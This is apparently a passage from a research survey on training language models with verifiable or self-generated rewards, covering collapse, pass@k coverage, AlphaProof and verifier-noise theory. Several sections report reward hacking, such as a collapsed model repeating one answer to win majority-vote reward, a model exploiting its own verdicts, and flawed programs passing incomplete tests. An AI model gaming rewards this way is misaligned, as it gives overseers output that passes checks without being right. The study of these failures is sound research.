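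*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports the clearest decline on DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 competition problems. The majority-vote run peaked after 400 to 600 steps, while the run with known answers kept improving. The majority-vote model achieved about 75% of the other model's final performance. On two easier or smaller collections, majority-vote training peaked as high as training with known answers, although it also collapsed on one of them after more than two passes through the problems. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This behaviour earns full reward under majority voting but not when answers are checked against a key.

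In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether better settings could prevent the decline. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the DAPO problems with five internal rewards, and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of solutions per problem and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems. Some rewards led the model to write very short answers, and others led it to repeat itself.

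He and colleagues conclude that the problem is probably fundamental. Two newer methods make this less certain:

- Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, combined agreement between answers with self-certainty, and restrained the 2% of words and symbols most responsible for the loss of variety. After 340 steps, their 1.5B model kept about 89% of its best GSM8K score and stayed close to the model trained on known answers. Models trained on either reward alone had fallen to 0%.
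- Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, rewarded agreement but trained only on the reasoning, leaving out the final answer itself, so that the model could not earn more simply by repeating a popular answer. Across nine benchmarks, their three models averaged 35.2%, 31.2% and 43.3%, against 35.6%, 31.5% and 43.9% with known answers.

Neither result shows that internal rewards can match known answers indefinitely. Joarder and colleagues' run covered about 43,000 problems, counting repeats, and the most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed only after about 70,000. Ye and colleagues' averages include coding and instruction-following tests, which can hide differences in mathematics. With internal rewards, their largest model scored 14.2% on AIME 2024 and 8.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 18.3% and 11.3% with known answers. These contests have few problems, so the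 differences are uncertain. Joarder's and Ye's groups also both trained on MATH, where a model's majority answer is right more often than on harder collections.

The results also depend on the starting model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that majority voting brought lasting gains only to models with extra mathematical training. A general 3B model improved at science questions and then collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty failed in every case. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that internal rewards at first improved base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, but tended to make instruction-tuned models worse. Majority voting had also failed with a Llama model, but Rahman and colleagues got it to work by first training the model on worked solutions. They had kept only solutions with correct final answers,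 so this earlier training relied on known answers.

A limited number of known answers may prevent much of the damage. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), supplying correct answers for selected problems where the majority answer was wrong substantially reduced collapse. But the experimenters used the answer key to find those problems, so a developer without one would have to guess which problems needed correct answers.

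On some tasks, models can also improve for longer without an answer key. He et al. trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and had each model judge its own solutions. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model exploited its own judgments, but their accuracy then recovered while true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned model went from just over 60% to more than 80%. He et al. classify this as an external reward because checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding the solution. But the model gave the verdicts, so the result is better evidence for self-verification on easily checked tasks than for external verification. A calculator or an answer key would have the further advantage that its verdicts don't change as the model changes.

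### What an answer key does not check

A correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which would be marked right against an answer key. Gupta and Joshi point out that this is a false positive only if the developer wants to reward valid reasoning and not just correct answers. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark of mathematics and engineering problems, includes solutions of this kind, and a verifier that checks only the final answer accepts them.

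Lucky guesses are more common when there are few possible answers. *Gazal-R1* (2025) found that a medical model could choose the right letter on a multiple-choice question through completely illogical reasoning. A random guess among four options earns the reward a quarter of the time. A Knights and Knaves puzzle with two people also has four possible answers, so the answer key Qi and colleagues used must have rewarded some bad reasoning too. But guessing cannot explain the gains on the largest puzzles. With six or more people, a random guess has at most a 1 in 64 chance of being right, and the model trained with known answers solved about 30% of these puzzles.

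A model can also memorize the answers. Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems, rewarding them for matching the known answers. A Llama 3B model was close to its maximum reward after 55 steps but had improved by only 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-1.5B took 170 steps to get that close and improved by 32.1 points. Another language model, used to check the reasoning, flagged many of Llama's correct answers as not following from the steps before them. Eight problems is an extreme case, but the two models improved by very different amounts even though both were trained with a perfectly accurate answer key.

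Incomplete unit tests have a similar weakness. Suppose a program should find the largest number in a list, but it starts from zero and updates this value only when it finds a larger number. It wrongly returns zero for a list of negative numbers, but it passes if no test includes such a list. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that developers still use the share of tests passed as a reward on MBPP, a standard set of short programming tasks, without checking whether the tests are adequate. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) points out that suitable tests for changes to a whole software project may be unreliable or may not exist.

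## Does a perfect verifier remove the bound or only move it?

A perfect verifier usually moves the bound without removing it. When every verdict is correct, training no longer reinforces wrong answers that the model believes. But the model must still write a correct answer before the verifier can accept it, so progress now depends on coverage. Researchers disagree about whether training can extend coverage or only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

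### Why rare correct answers are hard to learn from

Reweighting cannot raise the probability of an answer that starts at zero, but few answers start at exactly zero. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model normally gives every possible next word some probability, however small. Suppose a generator solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training gives correct answers 1,000 times the weight of wrong ones. If the new generator copied those weights exactly, its accuracy would rise from 0.1% to 50%. With unlimited samples, a perfect verifier could therefore teach a model almost any correct answer.

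Real training uses few samples, often 8 or 16 per problem. If p is the generator's success rate, the chance that n samples contain no correct answer is (1 − p)^n:

| Success rate | 8 samples | 64 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 94% | 77% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

At a success rate of 0.001, even 64 samples contain no correct answer 94% of the time. Such a group gives GRPO no learning signal, and going through the problems repeatedly helps only a little. After twenty passes with eight samples each, or 160 attempts per problem, there is still an 85% chance that none is correct.

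Meanwhile, the correct answer may become even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) explains that training on other problems changes the same parameters and makes the model more confident in general. The probability of a rare correct answer can fall to nearly zero before training ever samples it. This can happen without any verifier error, because the verifier never receives the answer.

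### A small experiment with an exact checker

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested repeated self-training with a verifier that makes no errors. The tasks resemble Flash Fill, the spreadsheet feature that works out a text edit from examples. The model sees two examples of an edit, such as extracting the surname from an email address, and must write a program that performs it. An interpreter then runs the program on examples the model has not seen and compares its output with the correct strings, character by character.

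Strozzi first trained the generator, Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters), on tasks of this kind. In each round, the generator wrote programs for new tasks, and Strozzi trained the next version only on the programs that passed. Strozzi used no larger model. Strozzi ran two rounds, repeated the whole process four times with different random seeds, and tested the resulting models on 200 easy tasks and 200 hard ones.

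The gains shrank from the first round to the second. Averaged over the four runs, pass@8 on the easy tasks rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the hard tasks, it rose by 5.1 points and then 2.8. The table shows the results of one run.

| Attempts | Easy, before | Easy, after two rounds | Hard, before | Hard, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 38.0% | 22.5% | 33.0% |
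| 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

The trained model scored higher than the original model with 8 attempts, but with 64 it scored lower in all four runs, on both sets of tasks. Going from 8 attempts to 64 raised the original model's score on easy tasks by 22 points and the trained model's by only 8.5, so the trained model's extra attempts presumably repeated one another more. The trained model fell behind even though its training data became more varied, with the number of different correct programs kept for each solved task rising from 2.8 to 4.1 during training.

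Strozzi attributes the shrinking gains to the model running out of tasks within its reach, but the single-attempt scores cast doubt on this as a full explanation. In the second round, single-attempt accuracy rose by only 2 points on the easy tasks and half a point on the hard ones. On the easy tasks, it was still 30 points below the original model's accuracy with 64 attempts. Some of that gap may be impossible to close, since two examples do not always determine which program is right, but progress seems to have slowed well before the model had learned everything within its reach.

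The experiment was small, with one compressed model on a single graphics card, one invented language and two rounds of training. At 64 attempts, the trained models were behind by 6 to 15 tasks out of 200. Strozzi also notes that nothing in the setup encouraged the model to explore, so longer reinforcement learning might give different results.

### Does training reach problems that the base model could not solve?

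Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had already found the same reversal in larger models. They compared base models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

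Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could solve nearly every AIME 2024 problem that the trained model could. The base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they tested this on only two problems. They conclude that RLVR mainly concentrates probability on answers the base model could already sample.

Even by this account, training leaves most of the base model's ability unused. Yue and colleagues trained one model with six reinforcement learning algorithms. With every algorithm, single-attempt accuracy on new problems was about 43 points below the base model's pass@256, far short of the upper limit that coverage sets.

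Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5B model for far longer than usual, on a wide range of tasks. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, which they periodically reset so that the model could keep changing. According to Strozzi's summary, pass@k rose for every k they tested, and the trained model solved problems that the base model never solved, including graph-colouring puzzles of a size absent from the training data.

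Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on *ProRL*, retested its models with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question on most tasks. Of about 3,400 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the base model did not, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. All eight trained models in the study lost more questions than they gained, though some differences were tiny. One 14B model, for example, gained 16 and lost 23.

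The results on individual tasks partly support both positions. On one hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model solved 96% of puzzles on a single attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On another graph-colouring task and two other kinds of puzzle, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. Long training therefore made some new problems solvable, but this was the exception. The rise from 12% to 96% is still a large gain in single-attempt accuracy, which is what the bound measures, even though the base model could already solve all of those puzzles with enough attempts.

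### What many attempts can and cannot show

Even hundreds of failed attempts don't prove that a base model can never solve a problem. If the model fails 256 times, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 16,384 failures, the upper limit is about 0.02%.

Chance can also make a problem look newly solved. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calculates how easily this happens. Suppose a model fails all 256 attempts before training and succeeds in one of 256 afterwards. If its success rate has not changed, the success was equally likely to fall in either set, so it is very weak evidence of improvement. Five successes would all fall in the later set only 3% of the time. However, chance should produce about as many losses as gains, so it can't explain why the ProRL model lost 175 questions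 and gained only 48.

Lucky guesses are a further problem when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. This makes it hard to interpret Wu and colleagues' result that a base model solved 93% of AIME 2024 problems within 8,192 attempts, against 83% for ProRL. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the AIME problems that their models solved least often. They found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge from the base model, and for four of six from the trained model. Programming tasks with thorough tests are more reliable because a guess will almost never pass, and Yue and colleagues saw the same reversal on those.

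Chen and colleagues argue that a fall in pass@256 can hide progress. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems for 20 passes. Early in training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it later lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

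Their explanation is that most of the training goes to the wrong problems. If a model gets a problem right in one of eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so more practice on that problem can hardly raise pass@256. It can, however, narrow the model's range of answers and make it stop solving other problems. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on harder benchmarks. To get any signal from these problems, they gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, which shifted probability away from it and toward answers the model had not yet tried.

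This result casts more doubt on Yue and colleagues' conclusion than on their measurements. Standard RLVR tends to reduce coverage, but this seems to be partly due to how developers choose the training problems. The reduction does not show that a perfect verifier cannot help a model solve problems it could not solve before.

### Ways to extend coverage

Practice on easier problems can make harder ones solvable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives? (2026)* points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it will complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will complete the ten-step problem about 35% of the time, even if training never included a correct solution to a problem that long. The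 rule that zero stays zero applies to a single problem considered alone, but real training changes skills that many problems share.

Developers can also try to protect the rare answers a model already has. Zhou draws eight answers to each problem from the original model. If at least one is correct, the model trains on the problem as usual. If none is, a penalty keeps the model's answers to that problem close to the original model's. Over three training runs, this method achieved higher single-attempt accuracy and pass@256 than ordinary GRPO on a set of olympiad problems.

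Chen and colleagues concentrate training on the problems without a correct sample, while Zhou's method keeps the model from changing on those problems. Chen and colleagues' full method also gives some weight to problems with one to three correct samples out of eight. With the full method, pass@256 was 78.5% on OlympiadBench, the same as the base model's, and 81.1% on Minerva, compared with the base model's 80.9%. On AIME 2025 it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems. So far, both methods have done more to preserve coverage than to extend it.

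Worked solutions from an outside source can add answers that the model would almost never find itself. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate a stronger one had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, either with reinforcement learning or by imitating worked solutions. Reinforcement learning reduced coverage on four of six benchmarks, while imitation did not reduce it on any. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but imitation scored higher with 256 (66.9% to 55.2%). However, worked solutions contain far more information than a verdict of right or wrong.

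In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined a small number of worked solutions with a curriculum, in which the training problems change as the model improves. In each of three rounds, they sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed, trained it to imitate a teacher model's solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, and then applied GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The trained models could solve 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed 256 times, and lost the ability to solve only 38 that the base models had solved.

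These gains probably overstate the improvement in reasoning. Before training, two of the 8B models solved only 20% and 15% of MATH-500 on a single attempt, whereas the untrained Gemma 3 4B solved 76% in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Cut-off answers or formatting errors may explain such low scores. If so, the models partly learned to present their answers properly. The comparison with ordinary RLVR also changes both the curriculum and the teacher, so it can't show how much the curriculum would achieve alone.

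### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, is the most ambitious test of training with an exact verifier. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it combines new problems, search and a very long training run.

AlphaProof writes a proof one step at a time. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state of the proof, suggests next steps and estimates how many steps remain. Lean carries out each suggestion and rejects invalid ones. A search program then explores the most promising branches. Searching step by step makes rare proofs easier to find than sampling whole proofs would, because the search can continue from an earlier point after a bad step.

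The network first learned from code, mathematical text and about 300,000 steps from human proofs. To supply enough problems for reinforcement learning, a version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but they could still be used for training because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement, and Lean can check the result.

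A scheduling program chose which problems to attempt. It favoured new problems and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it allowed more search after each failure, up to a limit. The network trained on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. As it improved, it could solve harder problems, which gave it new proofs to learn from. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day).

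The final version of AlphaProof solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 search steps. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. In Strozzi's experiment, by contrast, the original model overtook the trained one once both had more attempts. As with pass@k, the AlphaProof comparison covers only the amounts of search that Hubert and colleagues tried, but it is good evidence that training expanded the range of problems AlphaProof could solve.

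For the hardest problems, AlphaProof can train further on a single target. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as simpler cases and possible intermediate results, and AlphaProof trains on these before returning to the original. The table shows the share solved in two sets of competition problems, excluding IMO geometry.

| Method and computing per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
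|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Giving the search 360 times as much compute raised the scores by about 11 points, and training on variants then raised them by another 15 to 17. But the longest training on variants used 1,000 times as much compute as the longest search, so the figures don't show which method would be better with equal compute.

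At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of training on variants for each. It failed on both combinatorics problems. Combinatorics was also its weakest subject on past IMO problems, at 20%, compared with 76% in number theory and 73% in algebra. The same perfect verifier checked all these subjects, so something else must explain the difference. One possible cause is the supply of training problems. In a test on 50 IMO problems, the translation system correctly formalized 33% of the combinatorics problems and 81% of the algebra problems.

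Lean's proof checking was only one of the outside contributions to this result. People wrote the original problems and the first proofs, and Gemini supplied the translations and variants. AlphaProof therefore shows that an exact verifier can support a large rise in ability when a system also has new problems and a good way to search, but it does not show how much the verifier alone would improve a model.

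Later systems have gone further with the same kind of check. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two of them solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition and that two have formalized solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Exact checking is evidently useful beyond competition problems. But we cannot tell from a finished proof how much of the success came from training and how much from search. To separate the two, researchers would have to run the same amount of search with the model as it was before reinforcement learning and see whether it also finds the proof.

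## Do random verifier errors lower the final level or only slow progress?

Random errors mostly slow progress. If a verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones and its errors are independent, repeated training should in theory reach the same level as with a perfect verifier. In practice, training may end before reaching that level, and a penalty for drifting from the original model can lower the final level. Errors in real answer keys do more lasting damage because the same error recurs each time the question is used.

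### Repeated filtering

Suppose a generator is right half the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 45 correct and 15 wrong, so the odds of a correct answer rise from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1. Each round of filtering multiplies the odds by the same number:

new odds = old odds × TPR / FPR

If training copies the accepted answers perfectly, accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, 90% and then 96%. The table compares this verifier with four others.

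| TPR and FPR | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 50% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 50% | 38% | 26% | 18% |

The second verifier is much weaker than the first, but it still gets the generator to 96%, in eight rounds instead of three. In the earlier example of self-verification, accuracy stopped at 77% because the model accepted the same wrong answers every time. Here, a wrong answer that passes in one round can fail in the next, so accuracy keeps rising toward 100%.

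The third verifier rejects half of all correct answers but still improves accuracy fastest, because it has the highest ratio of TPR to FPR. However, it accepts only 30 of the first 100 answers, compared with 60 for the first verifier, so the generator has to write twice as many to get the same number accepted.

### Why the sign of J decides the direction

GRPO also learns from rejected answers, so it depends on the difference between the two rates instead of their ratio. Rad and colleagues analyze it using this difference, which statisticians call Youden's index:

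J = TPR − FPR

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. J is negative if the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

Let b be the share of the generator's answers to a problem that are wrong. The average reward is q = (1 − b)TPR + b × FPR, which simplifies to TPR − Jb. Its standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). After GRPO normalizes the rewards, the average weights are:

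correct answer: (TPR − q)/σ = Jb/σ

wrong answer: (FPR − q)/σ = −J(1 − b)/σ

The two weights differ by J/σ. Verifier errors therefore weaken the preference for correct answers, but they reverse it only if J is negative.

To turn the weights into a speed, Rad and colleagues describe the model's choice between correct and wrong answers by a single number z, where b = 1/(1 + e^−z). Each wrong answer changes z by its weight times (1 − b), and each correct answer changes z by its weight times −b. Averaged over all answers, the change in z is −(J/σ)b(1 − b). A small change in z changes b by b(1 − b) times as much, so with a learning rate of η:

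db/dt = −η(J/σ)b²(1 − b)²

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong answers rises or falls. If J is positive, the share falls toward zero, unless the model never produces a correct answer. If J is zero, the share stays the same on average, and if J is negative, it rises toward 100%.

Rad and colleagues conclude that random verifier errors change how fast a model learns but not the final outcome. They estimate that a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one. The slowdown is worse near the end of training. The equation implies that the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but only 1/t if it sometimes does. Cutting the share of wrong answers from 10% to 1% would then multiply the total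 training time by about three in the first case and ten in the second.

### When random errors lower the final level

The same analysis predicts a lower final level when training includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. If b₀ is the original share of wrong answers and β is the strength of the penalty, the equation gains a second term:

db/dt = −η(J/σ)b²(1 − b)² − βb(1 − b)[ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(b₀/(1 − b₀))]

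Progress stops where the two terms cancel. A less accurate verifier weakens the first term but not the second, so the model ends up closer to its starting accuracy. Suppose it starts at 50% accuracy and η is ten times β. Accuracy settles at 93% with a perfect verifier, but at 82% with one that has a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 25%, and more training does not help.

An experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey used such a penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. Random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Leaving out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update, may have caused part of the drop. Restoring it in a short test raised the score with errors by about 6 points.

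### Tests with artificial errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 problems with no drift penalty, using eight programs per problem. They ran the unit tests on each program, then flipped the verdicts at random, at fixed rates. The table shows average accuracy on new problems after two passes through the training set, over five runs.

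| J | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The results clearly support the threshold at zero. They are weaker evidence about the final level, because accuracy was still rising when the runs ended after 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe where accuracy would level off.

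Of the two verifiers with a J of 0.3, the one that made false positives did more damage than the one that made false negatives, as the equation predicts for a weak model. When 87% of answers are wrong and the verifier accepts most of them, the reward's standard deviation σ is much larger, so J/σ is less than half as large as with false negatives.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* provides better evidence on the final level. It trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums with decimals, using each problem only once, and made the verifier randomly reject correct answers or accept wrong ones 20% or 50% of the time. The models learned more slowly but ended at about the same accuracy as in runs without errors. The one exception Gupta and Joshi note is that OLMo3-7B ended lower when the verifier rejected half of all correct answers.

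### When is filtered data better than the generator?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, had earlier derived a different threshold, for a single round of filtering. They asked when a new model trained only on a generator's accepted answers would outperform that generator. Their measure of verifier quality is:

p* = TPR / (TPR + FPR)

In an idealized problem with two possible labels and unlimited data, the new model becomes perfect if the generator's error rate is below a threshold, p*, and always wrong if it is above. p* is 0.5 for a verifier that accepts everything and 1 for a perfect verifier. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones has a p* of 0.75. If the generator is wrong 75% of the time, this verifier keeps 22.5 correct and 22.5 wrong labels out of every 100. Below that error rate, most of the accepted labels are correct, and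 with enough examples the new model can average out the wrong ones.

Feng and colleagues tested the measure on a small model that calculates eigenvalues, numbers that describe a matrix. After training on 200,000 examples, the model was within 1% of the right answer for 20% of matrices. When it listed 50 candidate answers, at least one was right for 60% of matrices, but the one it was most confident in was right for only 19%.

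A program that knew the solutions then filtered the model's answers, keeping every correct one and a randomly selected, preset share of the wrong ones. New models trained from scratch on up to 10 million of these examples. Without filtering, a new model did worse than the generator even with all 10 million. With perfect filtering, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model began to beat the generator at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that accepts about 54% of wrong answers.

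Feng and colleagues consider this close to the generator's error rate, as their theory predicts. But the generator was wrong about 80% of the time, so the match is rough. The experiment shows that a verifier with many random errors can make synthetic data worth using, but it covers only one round, so it doesn't show where repeated training would stop.

### Correcting rewards for known error rates

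If a developer knows how often a verifier makes each kind of error, simple arithmetic can correct the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The first, backward correction, replaces each reward r with:

(r − FPR) / J

With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, J is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. An accepted answer then gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 for a wrong one, the same as with a perfect verifier. However, dividing by a small J makes individual rewards very large, which can make training unstable.

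The second method, forward correction, requires only the false-negative rate, here 20%. Accepted answers get a weight of +0.2 and rejected answers get −0.8. These weights average zero for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training makes wrong answers less likely without, on average, penalizing correct ones.

The backward correction subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, and GRPO's normalization would cancel both steps. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values without normalizing them within each group. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* describes the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. This fits Rad and colleagues' theory, in which random errors slow learning.

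Cai and colleagues also tested forward correction with a real rule-based checker. A small language model called TinyV reviewed a random sample of the answers the checker rejected. They used the share it overturned as a running estimate of the false-negative rate. The table shows average single-attempt accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Checker alone | Language-model judge alone | Checker with appeals | Appeals and correction |
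|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The full method beat the checker alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. But appeals without the correction did worse than the checker alone for three of the four models, perhaps because TinyV also accepted some wrong answers.

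The gain may not come entirely from correcting errors. When the verifier rejects all eight answers to a problem, a model trained with ordinary GRPO learns nothing from that problem, whereas forward correction makes all eight answers less likely. Making rejected answers less likely can help a model find new ones even if the verifier makes no errors, as Chen and colleagues found when they gave every wrong answer a reward of −1. A comparison using forward correction with a perfect verifier would help separate the two effects.

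### Are the errors really independent?

Real verifier errors tend to occur together. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined about 25,000 groups of eight answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote to mathematics problems. The correlation between verifier errors within a group was 0.53, so eight verdicts provide only as much information as about 1.7 independent ones (8/(1 + 7 × 0.53)).

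The correlation depended on the form of the answer. It was near zero for answers with units written as text, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Xin cautions that problem difficulty may explain part of the correlation. If a checker makes more errors on hard problems, those errors will cluster in the same groups even if they are independent within each problem.

Errors are not necessarily more harmful when they are correlated. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks and reversed 10% of the verdicts in different patterns. The score on new tasks mainly reflects the share of unit tests passed. At the end of training, it was 0.884 without errors, 0.883 when they reversed the verdicts for whole groups of programs, and 0.863 when they reversed the verdicts for individual programs.

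Reversing a whole group reverses all its weights, so if this happens 10% of the time, the average update still points in the right direction, at 80% of its normal strength. Independent errors can also create weights where there should be none. With pass-or-fail rewards, a group of eight correct programs should have no effect. But at a 10% error rate, the verifier has a 57% chance of rejecting at least one of them. If it rejects exactly one, that program gets a weight of −2.65 even though it is as good as the others.

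Plesner and colleagues found that whole-group errors at rates of up to 20% lowered the average of two late scores by less than one point, though the confidence interval at 20% ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They drew new errors each time a problem came up, so these results do not apply to a verifier that always makes the same mistake on a given problem.

Errors that depend on the format of an answer are more damaging, and a positive J does not guarantee progress when they occur. In another experiment by Cai and colleagues, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, such as decimals, so J was positive for every format, at 0.75 or 0.35. Training without a correction still lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with backward correction raised it to 31.2%, and training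 with forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

### Training with wrong answer keys

An error in an answer key affects every attempt at the problem. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes earlier findings that models learn almost as well from wrong keys as from correct ones. One influential dataset used supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the key, but eight of the 20 that Zhu and Kang checked were correct. They removed 16.4% of the full dataset because the answers in the key matched a valid one.

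They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. Accuracy was 9.0% lower than with correct keys on MATH-500, 10.0% lower on AIME and 8.5% lower on AMC, another set of competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in a box. Accuracy had stopped improving after three passes through the data, so the wrong keys lowered the final level and did not just slow learning. With 10% of the keys wrong, accuracy was only 1.5% lower.

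Rad and colleagues' theory can explain this if J is calculated separately for each problem. When the key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches the key. J is then negative for that problem, even if its average across the dataset is high. These wrong keys were answers Qwen itself had produced, so it could easily find them again. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys.

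When half the keys were wrong, forward correction did about as well as ordinary GRPO, even though Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) argues that methods based on such rates are poorly suited to RLVR because a problem can have any number of different wrong labels. An overall error rate also does not show which keys are wrong.

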